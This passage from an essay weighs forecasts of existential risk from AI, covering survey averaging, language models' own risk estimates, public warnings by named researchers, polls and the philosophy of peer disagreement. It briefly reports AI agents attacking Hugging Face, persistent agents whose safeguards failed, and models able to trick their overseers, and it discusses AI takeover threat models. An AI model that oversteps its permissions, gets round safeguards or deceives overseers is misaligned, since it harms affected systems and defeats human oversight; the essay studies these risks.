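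Several of the shorter-term predictions can now be checked, and neither group did well. The superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the AI experts gave it about 9%. AI reached gold-medal standard that year. The AI Impacts respondents made a larger mistake about mathematics. In 2023 they expected AI to need 27 years to solve long-standing problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI announced its solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, three years later.

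These mistakes are evidence that both groups underestimated the speed of progress, at least in mathematics. They don't directly show that the groups underestimated the danger, since AI could advance quickly and still behave well. But the risk by 2031 depends far more on the speed of progress than the risk by 2100 does, so correcting for the mistakes should raise the 2031 estimate by a larger proportion than the 2100 estimate.

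By 2026, the superforecasters no longer expected slower AI progress than the experts did. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they expected AI to succeed 80% of the time at eight-hour software tasks by 2028, while the experts expected this by 2030. The superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk date from 2022, and their expectations about AI have changed a lot since then.

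The institute's panel had a different problem, caused by the form of one question. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked members what percentage of the panel would say, in December 2030, that each description fitted the world best. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Critics pointed out that a predicted share of votes is not a probability, and the institute corrected its report. Suppose one expert sees a 23% chance that progress will be so clearly rapid that the whole panel votes for that description, and expects no votes for it otherwise. Another is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to exaggerate and call it rapid. Both would answer 23%, although the second thinks rapid progress has no chance.

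Forecasters use votes of this kind because "rapid progress" has no official measurement, so someone eventually has to judge who was right. A vote could not settle forecasts of human extinction, because no one would be alive to take part.

### Averaging people who disagree

Suppose five experts put the risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 90%. The mean of their answers is 21%, but the median, the answer in the middle, is 5%. Some forecasters prefer to average the odds. A probability $p$ corresponds to odds of $p/(1-p)$, and the geometric mean multiplies the five odds together and takes the fifth root:

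$$\left(\prod_{i=1}^{5} \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\right)^{1/5} \approx 0.056.$$

Odds of 0.056 correspond to a probability of about 5%, which matches the median partly by luck. If the most worried expert had said 99% instead of 90%, the median would stay at 5%, but the mean would rise to 23% and the geometric mean to 8%. If instead the least worried expert had said one in a million, the median and the mean would hardly change, but the geometric mean would fall to 1.4%. A single answer of exactly zero would make the geometric mean zero, however worried everyone else was.

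The best choice depends on what the average is for. The median is best for describing what a typical expert thinks, because a few extreme answers cannot move it. The mean suits someone who believes that one of the five experts is right but doesn't know which, since it gives each a one-in-five chance. With the geometric mean, if new evidence leads every expert to triple their odds, the combined odds also triple, which is not generally true of the other two. But the geometric mean is very sensitive to tiny probabilities, and people are bad at telling one in ten thousand from one in a million.

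In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the mean estimate for extinction or disempowerment was 16.2%, more than three times the median of 5%. A journalist could truthfully report either figure as researchers' estimate of the risk. In 2024 the median doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only to 18.3%. Many respondents choose round numbers such as 5% or 10%. When the share choosing 10% or more rises from slightly below half to slightly above it, the median jumps from 5% to 10% even though few people have changed their minds.

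The choice also affects forecasts of dates. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the questions about tasks and occupations, and showing the range that contains the middle half of the answers. This is better than quoting 2047 alone because it shows the disagreement. But this approach cannot show which of the two questions the respondents understood.

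A large number of answers also does less to improve an average than people tend to assume. If researchers have read the same books and made the same mistakes, their errors don't cancel out. When each pair of estimates has errors with a correlation of $\rho$, the average of $n$ estimates is only as accurate as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. For the 1,489 people who answered the questions about extinction in 2024, a modest correlation of 0.1 would reduce that to about ten. The real correlation is unknown, but asking another thousand people with the same training would add very little.

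### Asking the machines

In November 2026, the psychologist Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the AI Impacts question (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). The median answer was 10.0%. The middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human answers to the same question in 2023. In nearly all the models' answers, the most likely cause was loss of control over AI.

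The models' training explains their agreement better than any insight into the danger does. They learned from human writing, which contains the surveys and many discussions of them, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, polls, experts, researchers, scholars or forecasters. Kauk himself says that the answers are not independent judgements. A model trained on that writing would probably answer about 10% whether the real risk was 0.1% or 50%, so its answer has a likelihood ratio close to one and is little evidence about the risk. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for correlated errors makes the 241 models worth about two independent estimates, and even those two would mostly repeat the human surveys.

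More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates of the risk, a pattern that is harder to explain as repetition. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for a model priced at $0.03 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or part of one) to 13.2% for one priced at $16. Better models may assess the danger more accurately, but they may also recall the published surveys more accurately, or their developers may have trained them to write about the subject more seriously. Newer models did not give higher estimates than older ones, although one might expect them to if greater ability raised the estimates. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates either, though it raised the upper end of the range that models gave as possible.

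Kauk suggests a better test, which is to train a model without published estimates and see what estimate it produces. That estimate would still depend on human arguments about AI, but not on other people's numbers. Without such a test, someone who has already taken the human surveys into account has almost no reason to change their credence when 241 language models produce similar estimates.

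## How much public warnings by prominent figures prove

The warnings that make the news come from named individuals, whereas surveys combine the answers of people most readers have never heard of. Readers can therefore check a warning against the person's earlier statements and consider what that person stands to gain and who influenced them. The exact wording is worth checking first, because reports often leave out the date or the conditions.

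### What the speakers said

In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks won him a Nobel Prize the next year. The statement gave no probability or date, so someone who put the risk at one in a thousand this century could honestly have signed it.

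Later warnings were more specific. In April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a scenario with two endings. In one, the race to build better AI continues and AI kills nearly everyone in 2030. On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a series of posts. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reprints the posts along with replies from staff at several laboratories, including Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research.

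Paul Christiano, who helped invent the training method that made ChatGPT possible, joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation the same week. Two months later he gave three public lectures, transcribed in Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) gives the views of Hinton and Yann LeCun. Two other figures come from interviews with laboratory researchers. Neel Nanda's is in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, and Geoffrey Irving's is in Punto Informatico's *Superintelligenza artificiale*.

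| Speaker | Outcome | By when | How likely | Stated condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2023 statement | Extinction | No date | No figure | None |
| Kokotajlo and co-authors, 2025 | AI kills nearly everyone | 2030 | No figure | The race continues |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Everyone dies | No date | Almost certain | Somebody builds superintelligence with anything like present methods |
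| Coxon, September 2026 | AI kills everyone | End of the decade | "Could" | None |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | More than 10% | None |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | Three years | "High risk" | None |
| Christiano, November 2026 | AI takeover | No date | About 50% | Developers build AI in the fastest and easiest way they can |
| Hinton, August 2026 | "Doom" | No date | 10–20% | None |
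| Nanda, September 2026 | Extinction | No date | At least 10% | None |
| Irving, September 2026 | Extinction | No date | About 50% | None |
| LeCun, 2026 | "Doom" | No date | Much less likely than a nuclear holocaust | None |

Only three of these warnings give a date within the five-year window, and none of the three gives a probability. Coxon's also partly reports what other people believe. He wrote that the people who build AI sincerely think it could kill everyone before the decade is out. That statement could be true even if they all put the chance at 2%.

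The press made several of the warnings stronger. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* quotes Hubinger correctly, but the summary above the article changes "within the next decade" to "this decade", which makes his deadline about six years earlier. Zeteo ran a headline about nine experts warning that AI could kill everyone "very soon", but one of the nine, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, wrote that he did not know his probabilities for literal extinction. Scribner understated the warnings, writing that researchers had acknowledged a "non-zero chance", which almost anybody would accept.

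Christiano's warnings most often lost their conditions when others repeated them. In September he wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. The headline of Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns AI* mentioned the deaths but not the condition. Rob Wiblin, who introduces Christiano's lectures, first says that Christiano's 50% risk estimate applies if nobody takes significant additional precautions, but by the end of the same sentence he talks about driving the risk "down from 50%" without repeating the condition. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that the podcaster summarised Christiano as seeing a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the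 government within a year, if nobody slows down. That figure concerns only the first premise, because such an AI might never try to overthrow the government.

The speakers put little weight on their numbers. Hinton told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". Christiano told his audience that any number was an expression of subjective opinion, and LeCun also calls every guess a wild one. Still, someone who guesses 10–20% doesn't think the risk is one in a million. A statement without a number can also imply one. Christiano said that AI was the most likely cause of death for most people in the room. In rich countries the leading cause of death, cancer or heart disease, accounts for roughly a quarter of deaths. For AI to be more likely than that, its probability $p$ has to satisfy $p > 0.25(1-p)$, so he must put it above one in five over their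 lifetimes.

LeCun's dismissal is also less extreme than it sounds. If he thinks a nuclear holocaust has a 1% chance each year, or about 5% in five years, and that doom from AI is a tenth as likely, he would put the five-year AI risk at 0.5%. That is within the range that surveys of AI researchers suggest. Hubinger's 10% over a decade, spread evenly, is about 5% in five years. On these assumptions, their estimates would differ by a factor of ten, which is a large disagreement, but neither man would be certain of the outcome.

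### Five tests for choosing between experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree about something the novice cannot judge. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of their expertise, their interests and biases, and their track records. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, doubts that novices can reliably use this evidence to reach a better justified judgement. But readers will react to the warnings anyway, and Goldman's tests are at least better than trusting whoever sounds most certain.

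Christiano has warned of a high risk of AI takeover within three years, and LeCun dismisses that risk. Both have done important work on AI, so their disagreement is a good test of how much a prominent figure's warning proves.

Goldman distinguishes esoteric claims, which only experts can check, from exoteric ones, which novices can check too. Some of Christiano's claims are exoteric. For example, anyone can confirm that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. But his most important claim is esoteric. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano thinks fully automated research could produce more algorithmic progress in six months than the field has made since 2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Christiano concedes that the evidence is uncertain. LeCun's argument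 that language models don't understand the physical world is equally hard for a novice to assess.

Goldman suggests that novices who cannot judge the arguments look at which expert answers the other's points. LeCun has long argued that AI has no reason to seek power because it did not evolve an instinct to survive or dominate. In a public exchange in 2019, the computer scientist Stuart Russell replied that instrumental convergence would give a machine a reason to stay switched on without any such instinct. LeCun answered that only very foolish designers would give a powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. That answer was reasonable then, but it is weaker after a summer in which competent developers ran thousands of persistent agents whose safeguards failed.

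Christiano therefore does somewhat better on this test, but only on the question of whether AI would misbehave. Goldman also warns that polish is a poor sign of expertise, and three evenings of lectures look more impressive than a social media post.

### Ten voices from one circle

Christiano seems to have the most agreement from other experts, by a clear margin. In September 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, including Nanda and Irving, about the dangers of superintelligence.

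However, Palisade says that its sample is not representative. According to the Czech site Smartmania, it approached people through its contacts, the people who agreed mainly had something to say, and safety teams are over-represented. It had filmed 22 interviews and published 12. The only interviewee from Anthropic was Jeffrey Ladish, a former employee whom *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish* (Filan, 2024) introduces as Palisade's director. The leading laboratories employ thousands of people, so Palisade could have found twelve frightened employees even if only one in a hundred were frightened. The twelve interviews are therefore almost no evidence of how common the fear is.

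The interviews might still be evidence of danger if each person had reached the same conclusion independently. Goldman shows what that requires. Let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two experts each believing a claim $H$. The second expert's belief adds something only if

$$P(Y \mid X, H) > P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H).$$

A second expert's agreement adds evidence only if, given that the first expert believes the claim, the second is more likely to believe it if it is true than if it is false. A guru's disciples fail this test because they would agree with him whether or not the claim is true. Someone who agrees with the first expert only 40% of the time also adds no evidence if that rate is the same whether the first expert is right or wrong.

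Suppose a woman gives a catastrophe a 2% chance and then hears ten warnings, each of which she considers 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. If the warnings are independent, she should multiply her odds of 1 to 49 by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, which raises her estimate to 54%. If instead the last nine people mostly share the first one's reasons, each of their warnings might multiply her odds by only 1.03. All ten warnings together would then multiply her odds by $1.5 \times 1.03^9$, or just under 2, which raises her estimate to about 4%.

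The second calculation fits the 2026 warnings much better. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* traces modern alignment research to Eliezer Yudkowsky, and reports that many of today's most prominent researchers credit his writings, including a long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, with bringing them into the field. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, mentions that Christiano wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016 with Dario Amodei, later Anthropic's chief executive. Hinton co-founded the foundation that organised Christiano's lectures. Several of the employees in Zeteo's list were replying directly to Coxon or Hubinger.

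But Goldman also gives credit to someone who examines another person's reasons, looks for objections and then agrees. Christiano argued with Yudkowsky in public for years, and in 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, while Yudkowsky thought doom was nearly certain. Hinton is an even better example, because he spent decades working on neural networks outside this circle and began warning the public about extinction only in 2023. Christiano's and Hinton's opinions are probably stronger evidence than all the others in the table combined.

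The sceptics aren't fully independent either. Until recently, most academics considered alignment research "very fringe", the Montreal professor David Krueger told Transformer. Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared their attitude to people's suspicion of someone who wants to recruit them to a religion. That social reaction would have been much the same whether or not the alignment researchers were right. Sceptics outside the field add little on the technical questions. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* says that its two writers have no expert knowledge of AI. Their careers criticising apocalyptic claims about the environment taught them to examine closely how a predicted disaster would happen. This is good advice, but following it cannot establish how capable AI will be in 2030.

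### Who vouches for the experts

Recognition from others does little to show whether Christiano or LeCun is more credible. Christiano was head of safety at the US government's main AI agency. OpenAI gave him a seat on its foundation's board, and Patel calls him the world's leading AI safety researcher in *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover*. LeCun, who dismisses the danger, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, with Hinton and Bengio, who both warn of it.

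Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because people give them to those who have mastered what the givers already accept. Christiano's reputation as a safety researcher comes largely from a field whose members already think AI is dangerous. LeCun won his award for work on neural networks, so it is evidence that he understands how to build them, but not necessarily how they will behave when they are far more capable.

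### Are the warnings marketing?

Interests can distort the opinion of an honest expert. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38% of nonprofit-funded studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Many people suspect that AI companies' warnings are similarly distorted, because calling a product powerful enough to destroy the world could help sell it.

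Critics have proposed at least two other motives. The Los Angeles Times reports the suspicion that leading companies want regulation that keeps out new competitors. The Breakthrough Journal mentions a theory that the companies want an excuse to slow their enormous spending on a race nobody can win. These theories can't all be the main explanation, because an advertiser wants customers to be impressed but calm enough to buy, while a company seeking an excuse to spend less needs politicians and investors to be alarmed.

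The warnings in 2026 do not look like advertising. If they were, the companies' executives should be the most dramatic and their staff should agree with them. Coxon wrote that executives soften their language for the press. In November, Novara Media's *OpenAI and Anthropic Staff Say Latest Models Will Soon Be Able to* (2026) relayed an Axios report in which at least 24 people at the two companies said that researchers could not control the most advanced models. Some added that the executives did not understand how large the risks were. They spoke anonymously, so none could gain fame from it. TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says* reported in March 2024, before the publicity, that laboratory employees were voicing fears in private.

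The theory about regulation is more plausible, since a company can lobby for rules that suit it while its staff are sincerely afraid. But Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, says that Anthropic circulated a draft federal law under which the government could halt the training of a model only by proving to a single court that the danger was imminent. Each order would expire after 45 days, and states would lose the power to stop a model. Wiblin campaigns for stricter rules, so his description may not be neutral. If it is accurate, Anthropic wanted a weak law, which would do little to keep out competitors. Such a draft would also make the company's public concern less convincing, but not that of its employees, who may have had no part in it.

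Anthropic also plans to tell investors, before it sells shares to the public, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies list as many dangers as they can in such documents because investors may sue over an omission. The warning is therefore not advertising, but it is only weak evidence of what the company believes.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, wrote that he would give up all his shares for a 1% better chance of surviving, and that the fear was not marketing. His statement proves little, because an advertiser would say the same and he still had the shares. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind was more helpful when she told Palisade's viewers to distrust her because a laboratory pays her.

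LeCun has interests too, since he founded AMI Labs, which is trying to build AI on different principles from language models. Investors are more likely to support it if they believe language models are a dead end. Christiano runs an alignment nonprofit that would probably receive more money if people were more worried. But he is also asking OpenAI and its rivals to slow down while serving on the board of OpenAI's foundation. This test gives a novice little reason to trust either man much more than the other.

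### What a resignation proves

A resignation is more convincing than a post because the person gives something up. News Anyway's *Meet the AI Whistleblowers Risking Everything to Expose Big Tech’s Blind Spots* (2026) says Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, and apparently gave up a large stake in the company. OpenAI later said it would not take such shares away, but he could not rely on that when he refused. Coxon gave up a job at one of the most sought-after employers in the world. His announcement gained him an audience, with more than 125 million views, but he could hardly have counted on that.

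Suppose researchers are ten times as likely to resign over their own warnings when they believe them as when they don't. A resignation is then strong evidence of sincerity, with a likelihood ratio of ten. But researchers who are sincerely mistaken are just as frightened as those who are right, and about as likely to resign, so the likelihood ratio for the warning being true is only a little above one. In 2011, followers of the American radio preacher Harold Camping left their jobs and spent their savings because they sincerely believed his prediction that Judgment Day would come on 21 May.

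A resignation would be better evidence that a warning is true if it revealed something only insiders had seen. Coxon spent three years helping to train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, so he might have seen such things. But he told CNN that he was afraid of AI being used to make itself more intelligent, not of today's models, and outsiders can assess that concern for themselves. The anonymous employees in November had worked with unreleased models, but the reason one of them gave, that models smarter than people will be able to trick them, does not depend on inside knowledge.

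People also resign for different reasons. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, left in the autumn of 2026 and said that the companies were not being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz notes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that Robinson is not especially worried about existential risk, so he is not one of the people who expect extinction. His resignation is still evidence that a leading laboratory was careless, which makes failures of control more likely. It is more persuasive because he was not already convinced that AI would kill everyone.

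Other people's silence is weak evidence that the danger is small. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI can dismiss most of its staff at will, and that dismissal could cost them large future payouts, so even a very worried employee may well say nothing. Mowshowitz describes the reaction to Coxon's post as a "preference cascade", in which people say publicly what they already thought because somebody else has gone first. If so, the burst of warnings in September shows that speaking had become easier, not that the danger had suddenly grown.

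### Who has been right so far

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about which experts to trust. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century in advance, but anyone can check the prediction by looking up on the day. Novices can now check some well-known forecasts about AI too.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: AI will be better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Five years later hospitals still relied on radiologists, and they continue to hire them |
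| Kokotajlo, 2021: training runs will cost $100 million and the US will restrict exports of AI chips | Both happened within about two years |
| LeCun, January 2022: no system trained only on text will learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Chatbots answered such questions correctly by the following year |
| Christiano, 2022: 8% chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | AI reached the gold-medal standard in 2025 |
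| Yudkowsky, 2022: at least a 16% chance of the same | The same |
| Marcus, March 2022: deep learning is "hitting a wall" | GPT-4 came out a year later, and progress has continued |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code within three to six months | Anthropic reported that share of its own code for November 2026 |

Sceptics have typically erred by saying that AI could not do something shortly before it did. LeCun could reply that writing a correct sentence about a table is not the same as understanding tables, but he had predicted that the system would fail. Those who warn of danger have tended to predict correctly what AI would learn to do, but to expect it too soon. Hinton's prediction, which he called "completely obvious", is uncomfortably similar to the one Musk made in 2014, since both gave five years, with ten as a fallback.

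A forecaster who gave a probability can be scored more exactly. AI did reach the gold-medal standard, and Yudkowsky had given that outcome at least twice the probability that Christiano had, and at least eight times the superforecasters' figure of about 2%. One question is far too few to rank anybody, but it shows that Christiano, who now predicts very rapid progress, once underestimated it, so he does not always expect too much.

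His predicted dates have moved much earlier. In 2023 he told Patel that there was a 15% chance of extremely powerful AI by 2030 and a 40% chance by 2040. Three years later he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three. He may have learned from the evidence, as people should, or he may have been swayed by the mood around him, and a novice cannot easily tell which.

Christiano's record on the speed of progress is therefore better than LeCun's. But neither man has a record on the danger itself, because none of these forecasts was about AI overpowering anyone.

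Christiano's one-in-three forecast will be easy to check by the end of 2027, provided that the laboratories do not slow down, but the arrival of superintelligence would be much stronger evidence for him than its absence would be against him. Suppose a sceptic gives superintelligence within the year a 1% chance. Its arrival would favour Christiano by 33 to 1, while its absence would favour the sceptic by only 0.99 to 0.67, or about three to two. One year without superintelligence should therefore reduce Christiano's credibility a little. If he repeated the forecast every year and superintelligence had still not arrived after five years, the ratio against him would be more than seven to one.

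## When it is rational to hold a minority view

Before asking whether a minority view is rational, it helps to specify the view and the group that rejects it. Nearly all AI researchers and forecasters disagree with the claim that AI will probably cause an existential catastrophe by the end of 2031, but most researchers and, it seems, most Americans agree with the weaker claim that the risk is too large to ignore.

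| Claim | AI researchers | Superforecasters | American public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk is not negligible (at least 1%) | Majority: the median was 5% in 2023 | Minority: the median was 0.38% in 2022 | Probably a majority: 63% see at least a "moderate" risk |
| The risk is at least 10% eventually | About half: 51% in December 2024 | Probably a minority | Unclear: 37% call the risk "significant" or "almost certain" |
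| A catastrophe will probably happen within five years | Small minority | Very small minority | Unknown: the poll gave no deadline |

No survey asked the experts about the last claim, but anyone who accepts it must also put the chance of an eventual catastrophe above 50%, and few researchers do. The superforecasters' figure covers only extinction by 2100, so it may understate how many of them would accept the first two claims. Putting the long-run risk at 10% is not a minority view among AI researchers. Only the last claim needs defending as a minority view, and the popularity of the other two doesn't support it.

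### What the polls asked

The table's figures for public opinion come from a Politico poll of 2,064 American adults, which the London firm Public First conducted online on 13–15 September 2026. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it moderate. Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?* reports that another 15% saw a very small risk and 7% saw none. The remaining 15% presumably had no opinion.

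The word "could" makes these answers hard to interpret. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 17% are almost certain AI *could* wipe everyone out, while Interia reports that they say it almost certainly *will*. A person can easily believe the first and not the second. Politico's own summary, quoted in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, is that 63% say AI "could destroy humanity one day", and "one day" may be centuries away.

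CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a poll published on 18 September, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, and that most "worry AI models will act on their own to harm people". Harming people is far less severe than destroying humanity, and people can worry about something without thinking it likely, as parents do about kidnappers.

Other polls worded the question differently. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about concern, while The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos that asked how high the risk was. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters for the magazine The Argument. Android Central reports another by Yahoo and YouGov.

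| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico, September 2026 | At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | Somewhat or very likely that "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% |
| ABC/Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
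| The Argument, May–June 2026 | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |

An activist could truthfully say that three-quarters of Americans fear for human survival, while an AI company could just as truthfully say that two-thirds don't see a high risk of extinction. The wording of the questions probably accounts for most of the differences, though some may reflect changes over time or different samples.

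Many people who gave alarming answers also don't seem to act on them. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues. More than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, or 25% of all voters, did not name AI. Perhaps they think nobody can prevent extinction, but it is at least as plausible that they were expressing a general dislike of AI and had never settled on a probability.

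Support for slowing AI down is also a poor guide to whether people believe AI could threaten humanity, because they may want a slowdown for many other reasons. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 55% said a slowdown would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. In the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 65% saw a high risk of it eliminating many jobs, far more than saw a high risk of extinction. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents.

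Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* rightly warns against treating majority opinion on this question as a guide to reality. Public First began its interviews five days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and one day after the company's chief executive called for a slower pace. Many respondents were probably repeating warnings they had just heard, so a reader who has already weighed those warnings should not count the public's agreement as further evidence.

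### A room where 50% was average

People usually judge whether their opinion is extreme by comparing it with the opinions of those around them, which can be very misleading. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard talk on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in March 2026. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions at the end.

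About 180 people came, and 89 answered the same anonymous questions before and after. The main question used the AI Impacts wording, with the added assumption that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded". Respondents chose from seven ranges. Before Soares spoke, the median answer was 40–60% and the mean, calculated from the middle of each range, was 50.5%. Among AI researchers in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%.

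Differences in the question and the format explain some of this gap. Only the Harvard audience was told to assume that nobody would interfere, and they picked from seven choices, while the researchers typed in their own numbers. The researchers' median of 5% would have fallen on the border between the two lowest choices at Harvard, and the five higher choices may have made it look oddly low. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with that title. Before the talk, 93% of them agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in 2023 and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

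Knowledge doesn't seem to explain the high estimates. People who had heard little about the arguments arrived with roughly the same estimates as people who had heard a great deal, which suggests that attendees came because they were already worried. By the end of the evening, the median had risen to 60–80%, so a person at 50% would have gone from average to mildly sceptical relative to the group. The share who felt very or completely confident rose from 17% to 28%.

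The talk changed newcomers' estimates most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to prove anything about experts, and the newcomers may have learned something true. But an hour with one of the most pessimistic writers on the subject is a poor sample of the arguments, even with a good interviewer, and Kestin and Soares acknowledge that some people may have felt pressure to agree.

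### What to do when equals disagree

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they are equally well informed about a question and equally good at judging it. In *Epistemology of Disagreement* (2007), David Christensen imagines two friends working out each person's share of a restaurant bill in their heads. They have always been equally reliable at this, but one gets $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen thinks each should become much less confident in their own answer and treat the two answers as about equally likely to be right.

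This is the equal-weight view, and Adam Elga defends a precise version of it in *Reflection and Disagreement* (2007). Before working out an answer, you could ask how likely you are to be right if you and your friend disagree. If your friend is your peer, the answer is one half. Elga argues that discovering a disagreement should not change that figure. If you could favour your own answer each time just because it was yours, then after a hundred disagreements you would conclude that you were the better judge, even though nobody had checked any of the sums.

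Suppose a man gives a catastrophe a 50% chance and meets one peer who says 5%, about the same outcome and the same date. A plain average gives 27.5%. Averaging the odds instead gives about 19%. If he faces a whole field at 5%, he has to move further. Because researchers share many of their errors, a survey of more than a thousand of them may be worth only about ten independent opinions. If he counts as one voice among eleven, his credence should be

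$$\frac{50\% + 10 \times 5\%}{11} \approx 9\%.$$

Averaging the odds gives about 6%. So pointing out that researchers copy one another, which is true, doesn't rescue anything close to 50%.

The same rule applies to a sceptic. A woman whose credence is 0.01% is much further from the field, in ratio terms, than the man is. A plain average with ten peers would raise her credence to about 4.5%, and a geometric mean of the odds would raise it to about 3%.

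Thomas Kelly objects in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005) that the equal-weight view ignores who reasoned well. Suppose the evidence supports 5%, and one person correctly says 5% while another mistakenly says 50%. On the equal-weight view, both should move to 27.5%, even though the first person was right. Kelly thinks the person who judged the evidence correctly is entitled to keep their estimate. On his view, the man who believes 50% may keep that estimate if the evidence supports it, and everyone else should move. If the evidence supports 5%, he should never have believed 50%.

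That seems true, but it is hard to apply, because a subtle mistake feels like sound reasoning to the person making it. Kelly's later paper, *Peer Disagreement and Higher-Order Evidence* (2010), is also less favorable to dissenters. In it, he treats other people's opinions as evidence to be weighed alongside the original arguments, and he accepts that the agreement of many independent peers can outweigh one's own reading of those arguments. On this view, someone who disagrees with a single peer might stay near 50%, but would need an unusually strong argument to do so against the equivalent of ten.

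Another objection is that the equal-weight view undermines itself. Many able philosophers reject it, so by its own rule, anyone who accepts it should lose confidence in it. Elga answers in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010) that a basic method for forming beliefs cannot consistently recommend abandoning itself. He compares such a method to a consumer magazine that rates other consumer magazines. If the magazine recommended a rival whose advice about toasters differed from its own, readers could not follow all of its recommendations at once. Elga therefore exempts the equal-weight view from its own rule. Critics find the exemption too convenient, but it is not obviously wrong.

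The objection gives the man at 50% a reason not to follow the equal-weight view mechanically, but no reason to think that his own estimate of AI risk is accurate. A sceptic could use the same objection to stay at 0.01%. If the man at 50% thought the equal-weight view and Kelly's early view were equally likely to be right, he might compromise between 9% and 50%, at about 30%, though it is disputed whether averaging over rules in this way makes sense.

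### When staying put is justified

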